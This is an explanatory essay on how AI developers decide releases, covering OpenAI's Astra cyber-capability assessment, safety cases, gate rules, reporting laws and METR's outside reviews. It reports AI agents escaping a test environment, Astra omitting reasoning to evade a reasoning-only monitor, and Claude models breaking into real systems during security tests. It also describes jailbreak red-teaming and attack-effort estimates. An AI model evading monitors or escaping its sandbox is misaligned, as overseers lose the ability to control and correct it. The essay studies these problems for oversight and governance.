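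OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had broken out of a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its training for two weeks while staff secured the research systems and extended monitoring. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the model that escaped had not been monitored because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

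The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. When it raises an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI needed better evidence than benchmark scores to confirm the Critical level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but that benchmark tests known flaws, some of which Astra may have remembered from training. The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI's experts therefore gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and told it to break in. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

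After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without this check, OpenAI could have counted a success against an easier target as proof that Astra could attack the public version. Astra also gained full control of the hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

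Outside results were less clear. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and its published expert tests covered two. OpenAI still declared Astra Critical on 1 September. This was the cautious reading of mixed evidence, since a false alarm would mainly cause delay and extra safeguards.

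The decision to release depended instead on evidence about whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also left the planted targets alone in the test built from the Hugging Face incident.

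But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI merely told Astra that such a monitor was watching, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and in some successful attacks Astra wrote no reasoning at all. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack. OpenAI's production monitors check both reasoning and actions, so this weakness matters less.

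The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The company restarted its large training run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place, and released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. At first, it gave access for advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers, and it applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky.

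Outsiders can follow the reasons for the Critical label more easily than the reasons for the release. The 2025 framework contains no safeguard standard for the Critical level and only commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified one. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still announcing a revision. On 1 September it described Astra's safeguards in detail and called them sufficient, but did not compare them with a published standard for the Critical level.

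### A safety case for misuse

A developer can make such a decision easier to check by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind uses one to assess the remaining risk of a model that has reached a critical level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how red teamers can supply the key number by measuring how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer puts that number into a model of how many attackers would still succeed, and compares the resulting risk with a limit.

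In this simplified example with invented numbers, fraudsters open an account with the email assistant and use it to impersonate a company's suppliers. The assistant's makers will accept at most 15 additional successful frauds a year. They estimate that 1,000 people a year consider such a fraud, and that anyone willing to spend the necessary hours succeeds. Five red teamers needed a median of 60 hours to find a reliable way past the safeguards.

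| Situation | Hours needed | Share willing to spend them | Successful frauds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 2% | 20 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 30% | 300 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 10 + 60 = 70 | 3% | 30 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds 10 frauds a year (30 − 20), so it meets the limit. Without them it would add 280.

The team should then check how easily the conclusion changes. If fraudsters were all as quick as the fastest red teamer, who needed 30 hours, the fraud would take 40 hours in total. About 6% would be willing to spend that long, and the assistant would add 40 frauds, well over the limit. If 2,000 people a year considered the fraud instead of 1,000, the assistant would add 20.

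The argument is weakest if someone publishes a way past the safeguards. Copying it might take one hour instead of 60, so the fraud would take 11 hours. If about 27% of would-be fraudsters would spend that long, the assistant would add 250 frauds a year for as long as the method worked. If such a method works for one week a year, the year's total is about 15, just within the limit, but two weeks would bring it to about 19. The safety case holds only if the company can find and block a published method within about a week, so the team should make that a condition of release.

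OpenAI lists similar measurements among its possible tests of safeguards, including red teamers' success for a given amount of resources and the time it takes to fix a new jailbreak. These are more informative than a refusal rate. If attempts were independent and no other safeguard existed, Astra's 91.5% refusal rate would mean one success in about 12 attempts, compared with one in 2.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker may need only an afternoon to make 12 attempts. Most of the effort an attack requires therefore has to come from filters, account bans and monitoring, so red teamers need to attack the complete product.

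The team can time its red teamers, but it has to guess how many people consider fraud and how long they would persist. Those guesses would be much worse for biological weapons, and the earlier attempts to calculate cyber risk produced estimates that differed by a factor of ten. This kind of safety case is still useful because it shows which guess the decision depends on. If a later red team needs only 20 hours, the company also knows at once that its earlier argument no longer holds.

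### Judgement or fixed rules

Critics of overall judgement worry that a company will always find a reason to release a profitable product. At OpenAI, the person who makes the final decision also answers for the company's commercial success, and the leadership appoints its own safety advisers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026, a move the company described as streamlining ahead of a possible stock-market listing. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

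A fixed rule offers less protection if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with plans it expects to achieve on its own and industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

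Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change was justified partly because some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Replying on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that Anthropic employees had described the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Both points can be true. A rule written years in advance may turn out badly, but outsiders can't rely on it if the company can drop it when it becomes burdensome.

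The GPT-4o update passed its tests, so a purely mechanical process would have released it without considering the testers' views. Defenders of judgement can cite this, but OpenAI also used judgement in that case and judged wrongly. It did not override a failed gate, and it attributes the mistake to misplaced trust in the user trial, not commercial pressure. In the Astra case, OpenAI used judgement to delay a valuable product before anyone had proved the danger. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has little reason to publish evidence of commercial pressure.

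A good rule is that the team may use its judgement to block a candidate that has passed its gates, but not to release one that has failed them. If the team believes that a gate failed because of a broken grader, it should repair the grader and rerun the test on both the candidate and the old version. This rule would have let the GPT-4o testers stop the launch, and it would prevent an impatient manager from releasing a leaking email assistant.

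Blocking every release that makes a tester uneasy would stop many sound updates. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates that pass all tests have a serious hidden flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to 6 flawed updates and 18 sound ones, so an objection would be right one time in four. A one-in-four chance of a serious flaw is too low to justify cancelling the update but high enough to justify delaying it a few days. The email assistant's team could use those days to write 200 requests designed to reveal whether the assistant acts too soon, and run both versions on them.

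For the most severe risks, this rule is not enough, because many of the thresholds have no number and people have to judge whether the model has passed the gate. A company can still agree beforehand on what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI, for example, treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. An equally clear rule for safeguards would help, so that a release could not go ahead merely because nobody had shown that the safeguards would fail.

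### Exceptions and testing time

Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if the appropriate internal governance function accepts the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical level, the exception also requires a safety case. The exception makes sense because a small release limits the harm and can produce evidence that the company lacks. It would become a loophole if the number of testers gradually grew into the thousands.

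Suppose the email assistant's team wants an exception because it has finished only 150 of the 299 planned cases by launch day, all without a leak. The upper limit on the leak rate is then about 2%, so the candidate has not met the 1% requirement. The company could release it to 1% of users while the team runs the remaining cases. Those users would receive about 10 attacks a month, so even a 2% leak rate would mean about one leak every five months. The exception should end on a fixed date, and someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should grant it, so that the team doesn't learn that unfinished tests have no consequences.

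Hurried tests usually make a model look less capable than it is, because drawing out an ability takes time. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its deadline, and that the delay had made them better. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and taking the best answer. To avoid rushed work, it extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. A longer interval improves each evaluation but leaves more time for a model's abilities to grow unnoticed.

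Outside testers often have even less time. The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily Astra could avoid monitoring, but it could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. It said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Independent evidence would have been particularly useful here because OpenAI's own tests had found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, but the company released the model without it.

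More computers can shorten an automated test, since the email assistant's 299 mailboxes can run in parallel, but they help much less when a specialist needs ten days to understand the product and try ideas. A developer can gain time by starting earlier. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds can give its staff a similar early start. The email assistant's team could book its red teamers for the first working version and keep a few days of their time for the final candidate.

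## What is written down about a release

If the email assistant leaks a customer's mail three months after its release, investigators will want to know which version the team released, which tests it had passed and who had agreed to any exceptions. By then the team may have changed the test suite, and the person who approved the release may have left. Without a record made at the time of release, the investigators will have to rely on people's memories.

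### The internal record

A good record lets a colleague who took no part in the release reconstruct the decision and repeat the tests. It identifies the exact candidate and the versions of the threat model, test suite and grader. It includes failed and abandoned runs as well as the successful one, and the status of every finding. It also gives the date the team set each gate rule, because a rule written after the results came in could have been chosen to let the candidate pass.

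The email assistant's record might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Build 118: model checkpoint C, instructions v31, mail and calendar tools, outgoing-mail filter v6, same randomness setting as the product |
| Threat model | Version 5, which added calendar invitations |
| Requirement | Leaks in at most 1% of opened messages that contain a planted instruction; signed by the head of product on 16 February |
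| Gate rule | At most 2 failures in 628 held-out attack cases, for 95% confidence; set on 20 February |
| Suite | Calendar attacks v3: 40 templates, 628 cases, one run each |
| Grader | Outbox-checking program v7 |
| Runs | 2 March, build 112: 9 failures, blocked. 9 March, build 118: 2 failures, passed |
| Effective sample | About 254 independent cases (correlation within templates of 0.1, estimated from two older versions) |
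| Findings | 40 in total: 34 repaired, 6 open, none of the open ones severe |
| Exceptions | None |
| Approval | Head of product, 10 March |
| Reopen the decision if | Someone confirms a leak, the assistant gets a new tool, the model or filter changes, or planted instructions exceed 1,000 a month |

Build 118 passed its gate, but a careful reader of this record would reject that result. The gate rule assumes that the 628 cases are independent, but they were built from only 40 templates and are equivalent to about 254 independent cases. This puts the upper limit on the leak rate at about 1.7%. With so few independent cases, even a run without failures would not have met the 1% requirement.

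A second problem is that the gate rule made no allowance for repeated attempts, and the list of runs shows that build 118 was the team's second attempt. If the team had split the 5% risk of false clearance equally between two attempts, it could have allowed at most one failure in each.

A record containing only "leak gate passed, 2 failures in 628" would have hidden both problems. The team should now withdraw the pass and write more templates. It should add the correction as a new, dated entry and leave the old one in place, so that investigators can see what the head of product knew on 10 March. It should also add a condition for reopening the decision, because the current list does not cover discovering a mistake in the test itself.

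### System cards

Most of this record stays inside the company. The public usually gets a *system card*, a document in which the developer reports a released model's tests and safeguards.

System cards change after publication. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card had six dated entries within a month of the model's release. In one, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. In another, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. It also added appendices for two smaller models and for its dots agents. A log like this lets readers check whether a figure they quoted earlier has changed.

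Comparing scores from different cards is risky. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. Scores would be easier to compare if each one came with the version of the suite and grader, as in the sample record.

### Documents required by law

New rules in the European Union, California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to do some of this reporting. The rules would not normally apply to a company that builds an email assistant on another developer's model.

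| Document | Who receives it | When it is due | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The public | Usually at launch | The developer's own decision, unless the card also serves as a legal report |
| EU Model Report | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | By the time the model goes on the market | Doubt about the reasons for accepting the risk; otherwise every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
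| California transparency report | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at release | Release of a substantially modified version |
| New York transparency report | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at release, from 1 January 2027 | Release of a substantially modified version |
| New York disclosure statement | A state office for AI | Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, from 1 January 2027 | Two years passing, a transfer of ownership, or a material change in the information |

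**European Union.** Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code, although they may choose another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models that could cause large-scale harm. It requires a Model Report that includes:

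- how the developer trained the model, how it expects people to use it, and the standing instructions it gives the model
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail
- how the developer made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it
- all relevant test results, with the methods, the scoring and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
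- the safeguards and their limitations
- available reports by outside evaluators, or the reason why none took part
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Random samples are better than examples picked by the developer, but five are too few to reveal rare failures. Five random cases from the email assistant's test would miss both leaks about 98% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and the developer must also include any individual run that matters for understanding a risk.

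A developer must update the report if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risk has become much weaker. Possible reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, a near miss, or evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The sample record omits this last condition. If the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It has five business days to send the AI Office an approved update, with a log of what changed and why.

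The first report may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim report with the reasons for release. Developers must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must track key decisions too, but can wait to compile that information until the AI Office asks for it. Waiting is risky for a decision such as a gate rule, because a document compiled two years later is weak evidence of when the team set the rule.

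California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

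The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A leak of a few private emails is far below that level, so even a large developer could leave the email assistant's leak test out of its report. For catastrophic risks, the law requires a summary but does not specify details such as the number of test cases.

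Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the original rules with ones close to California's. It requires the same contents in transparency reports and sets the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

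New York is stricter in some respects. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risk, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. New York's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours. The disclosure statement, which California does not require, names the developer's contacts and major owners but contains no test results. The new state office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may add reporting requirements.

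The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that one choice California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice is how detailed safety frameworks should be. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, which will work better if the reports are detailed enough to compare.

### Deciding when a change counts

OpenAI uses one internal process for both the EU and California. It records its risk assessment in a Model Report, which it treats as the transparency report under California law. It publishes details in a system card or other launch documents. It also documents why it accepts the remaining risk and what would undermine that reasoning. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects the risks have changed.

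OpenAI's rule for the six-month update is looser than the EU code's. Under the code, a developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, its tendencies and what it can access have all stayed the same. OpenAI's exception requires only that the model's abilities have not materially changed. A model that had become more inclined to deceive, but not more capable, might therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the code's. OpenAI could still update the report under its general rule, which applies whenever the basis for accepting the risk has been materially weakened.

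In California and New York, developers explain in their own frameworks when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. Even wording that seems clear can lead to disputes. Google's framework, for example, promised evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson, when asked about new risk evaluations, replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. For users, however, the updated mode could do much more. A trigger based on a measurable change, such as a 10-point gain on a chosen test, would leave less room for argument, though the developer would also need triggers for new tools and uses.

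Developers also revise their safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve such revisions. In their own accounts, developers did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. For 30%, they did not mention even the kind of commitment affected, and for the other 34%, they mentioned it without saying what had changed or in which direction. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to identify these clearly than changes that strengthened one.

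A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually. No second person coded the documents independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the practical lesson still holds. California and New York require a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework, but the justification need not list every change. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its policy that show every edit. In the one revision Zhu checked in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries clearly identified only three.

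Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had changed a file but kept its web address or version label. To detect such changes, Zhu stored a *hash* of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The email assistant's team could hash its gate rule and give the hash to someone outside the project on 20 February, so that it could later prove that nobody rewrote the rule after seeing the results.

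### How complete published evaluations are

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its criteria cover, for example, the number of test items, the exact model version, the grading, the uncertainty of the score and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

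*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria. No report more than partly met another eight, and none met the remaining seven at all. No report included an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

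Individual tests scored lower than this combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic reached 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. All three companies were among the most open, and STREAM did not yet exist when they wrote the reports.

Missing details can change how readers understand a result. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one right answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the models had to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of the original result could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier format may have hidden its progress.

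More recent evidence suggests that companies report more, but still not in the same way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a November audit, used five indicators to check what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about how well people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. All three now publish results, but Anthropic defines some of the measures differently, which makes comparison difficult. The audit presents its rankings as indicative because it relied on public documents.

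Signing the EU code seems to have had little effect on public documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public authorities, scored the documentation of 39 models. Models from signatories averaged 27.6, compared with 26.3 for the others. Signatories explained the use of their models better but disclosed less about training data and computing power. This may be partly because the other group contained more models with downloadable weights, whose developers have to explain more. Under the code, the fullest information goes to the AI Office, so these scores don't measure how much the regulator receives.

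A completeness score can also be high when the most important information is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) averages 28 fields with equal weight. If the email team filled in every field except the number of templates, its record would score 96%, but nobody could tell from the record that the pass was invalid. *Evaluation Cards* therefore checks separately whether a report contains what others need to reproduce a result.

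### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, since published attacks could help criminals and published test questions could contaminate later models' training data. But when a developer withholds its methods, outsiders can't tell a careful test from a careless one. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026). Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside institutes tested the model, but key parts of the risk assessment were redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety results.

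One proposal sets out three levels of disclosure for research papers. Normally, researchers would publish everything needed to repeat a test. If that would be dangerous, they would show it to confidential reviewers and publish a summary. If even that is impossible, they could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release. That restriction would give developers a reason to share their evidence, but it would affect them most where secrecy is most justified, for example in tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Developers would still have to decide whether to release such a model, and the rule would limit what they could claim in a paper without making that decision easier.

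Much of the secrecy is avoidable. Reed and colleagues argue that a developer can publish one example question, with dangerous details removed, and keep the rest of the test private. They also count a withheld detail as reported if the developer explains that it is sensitive and an outside party vouches for it.

In the EU, the AI Office receives the full Model Report unless national security law forbids it, but the published summary can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards. California and New York let developers black out parts of their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original for five years, but neither state's law requires the developer to send it to the state automatically. *Risk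 Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends confidential annexes for sensitive reports, and argues that confidentiality alone should not justify withholding important safety information from a regulator with the legal power to see it.

The email team could publish enough for others to check its leak gate without helping attackers. Readers need to know that the test had 628 cases from 40 templates, that the candidate failed two, and that this was the second attempt. They also need the estimated correlation, but not the text of any attack. Failure rates for each attack format are more sensitive, because attackers who learned that calendar invitations succeed ten times as often as invoices would know where to start. The team could show those figures to a reviewer in confidence and publish them once it has fixed the weakness.

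## How outsiders check a release process

A reader of the email assistant's published record could work out that 628 cases from 40 templates are too few to support the 1% claim. But an outsider would need access to more than that record to check whether the team tested build 118, or whether it ran the test five times and reported only two of the runs.

Outside checkers can retest the model to see whether it behaves as the developer reports, check the records to see whether the developer followed its own process, or judge whether that process, even if followed perfectly, could support the conclusion. A release can pass two of these checks and fail the third. For example, Build 118 might never leak in a retest and its paperwork might be in order, but a test equivalent to only 254 independent cases still could not establish a 1% limit.

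### Retesting the model

To repeat a developer's tests, outsiders need the release candidate itself and enough time to use it. Like red teamers, they need both the complete product and a version without safeguards. They should also write their own test cases, because the developer's cases miss problems the developer didn't think of.

A short retest is much better at refuting a claim than at confirming one. Suppose an auditor tries 100 unrelated new attacks on the email assistant (an invented number, like all the assistant's figures here). If none succeeds, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3%, so the auditor can't confirm the 1% claim. But if five succeed, that is strong evidence against the claim, since an assistant with a 1% leak rate would leak five or more times in only about 0.3% of such tests.

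METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR therefore could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. It still judged, partly from earlier trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

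Three months later, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 and had ten business days of access, including to the model's written reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. This was a sensible use of ten days, but if Anthropic's scores had been wrong, METR's conclusion might well have been wrong too.

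Government institutes also test models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can follow a trend across competitors that no single developer could measure. AISI says its December 2026 warning that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor drew on such tests. It depends on developers for early access and can run out of time for testing, as it did with Astra.

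Outside tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the open internet. An auditor's test environment therefore needs checking as carefully as the developer's.

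### Checking that the developer followed its process

An auditor can check a release process without running the model, but needs dated records, system logs and people who can explain them. The table shows how an auditor might review the email assistant's release, with an invented problem for each check.

| Question | What the auditor compares | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Did users get the version that the team tested? | Hashes of the model, instructions, tools and filter in the test log and in the live product | The team tested instructions v31, but the product uses v32 |
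| Did the team set the gate rule before it had results? | The hash that an outsider received on 20 February and the current rule | The hashes differ |
| Did the team keep its failed runs? | The list of runs and the bills for computing time | The record lists two full runs, but the team paid for three |
| Did the findings reach the test suite? | The 40 findings and the case numbers in the regression suite | Four findings have no test case |
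| Do the samples support the claim? | The number of templates, their correlation and the number of attempts, against the claimed limit | The 628 cases count as about 254 |
| Did someone approve every exception? | The gates that the team had to run, the gates it finished and the signed exceptions | The gate for wrongful refusals never finished, and nobody signed an exception |

A missing run matters because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The team could leave a failed run off its list, so the auditor should compare the list with a record the team does not control, such as the cloud provider's bill.

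The auditor should also choose what to inspect, because the team could easily leave out findings that have no test case. Even a random sample can miss them. If four of the 40 findings have no test case, an auditor who picks ten at random will miss all four about 30% of the time. Checking all 40 would avoid this and take little longer.

The version check needs repeating after release, because the team may change the assistant's instructions the following week. The auditor could compare the hashes again on a few unannounced dates.

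Preparing for an outside check can reveal a fault before the auditor has looked at anything. In July 2026, Anthropic announced three security incidents after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

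Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The wider search provides much stronger evidence than the earlier one, but it still relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude models. An auditor could read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared, or have a model from another company review them.

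### Judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion

To judge a developer's argument, a reviewer needs its full text, including the parts withheld from the public, and the data behind it. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a non-public version of the report, the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had also shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who sees both versions can tell the public whether the redacted passages change the conclusion.

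In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which had a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

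METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR also published an updated review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, when a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The report supports the rating with eight main claims, the first being that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Others are that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe unnoticed misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm from any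 misalignment that remains.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of this argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could therefore judge whether the evidence supported the rating, but could not check the evidence against logs or by testing the models.

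Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. An argument from limited ability no longer holds once that ability grows. If the email assistant were safe only because it could not attach files, the team would need a new argument for its safety when it added attachments.

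The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The second criticism is more serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. A method returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A result of "low" then reduces the chance of a high risk only from 20% to about 17%. If the method missed a high risk just 5% of the time, the same result would reduce that chance to about 1%.

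Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, and did neither. After feedback from the company, METR made minor changes but kept all its conclusions.

### A second review with much more access

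Anthropic gave METR far more information for an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The assessment matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the speed of AI progress as a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers between 12 August and 29 October, but did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

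Anthropic's public August report put the increase in speed at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Less than two" was accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

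The reviewers could not reach a firmer conclusion because the measurement is uncertain. Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about task difficulty. With deep access, METR could see that the company's public wording made the matter seem simpler than it was, but it could not determine whether the threshold had been crossed.

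Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

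### Who pays, who may publish and who controls access

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic changed considerably within a few months of 2026:

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 (September) | The model for ten business days, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
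| Review of misalignment risk (October) | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it; did neither |
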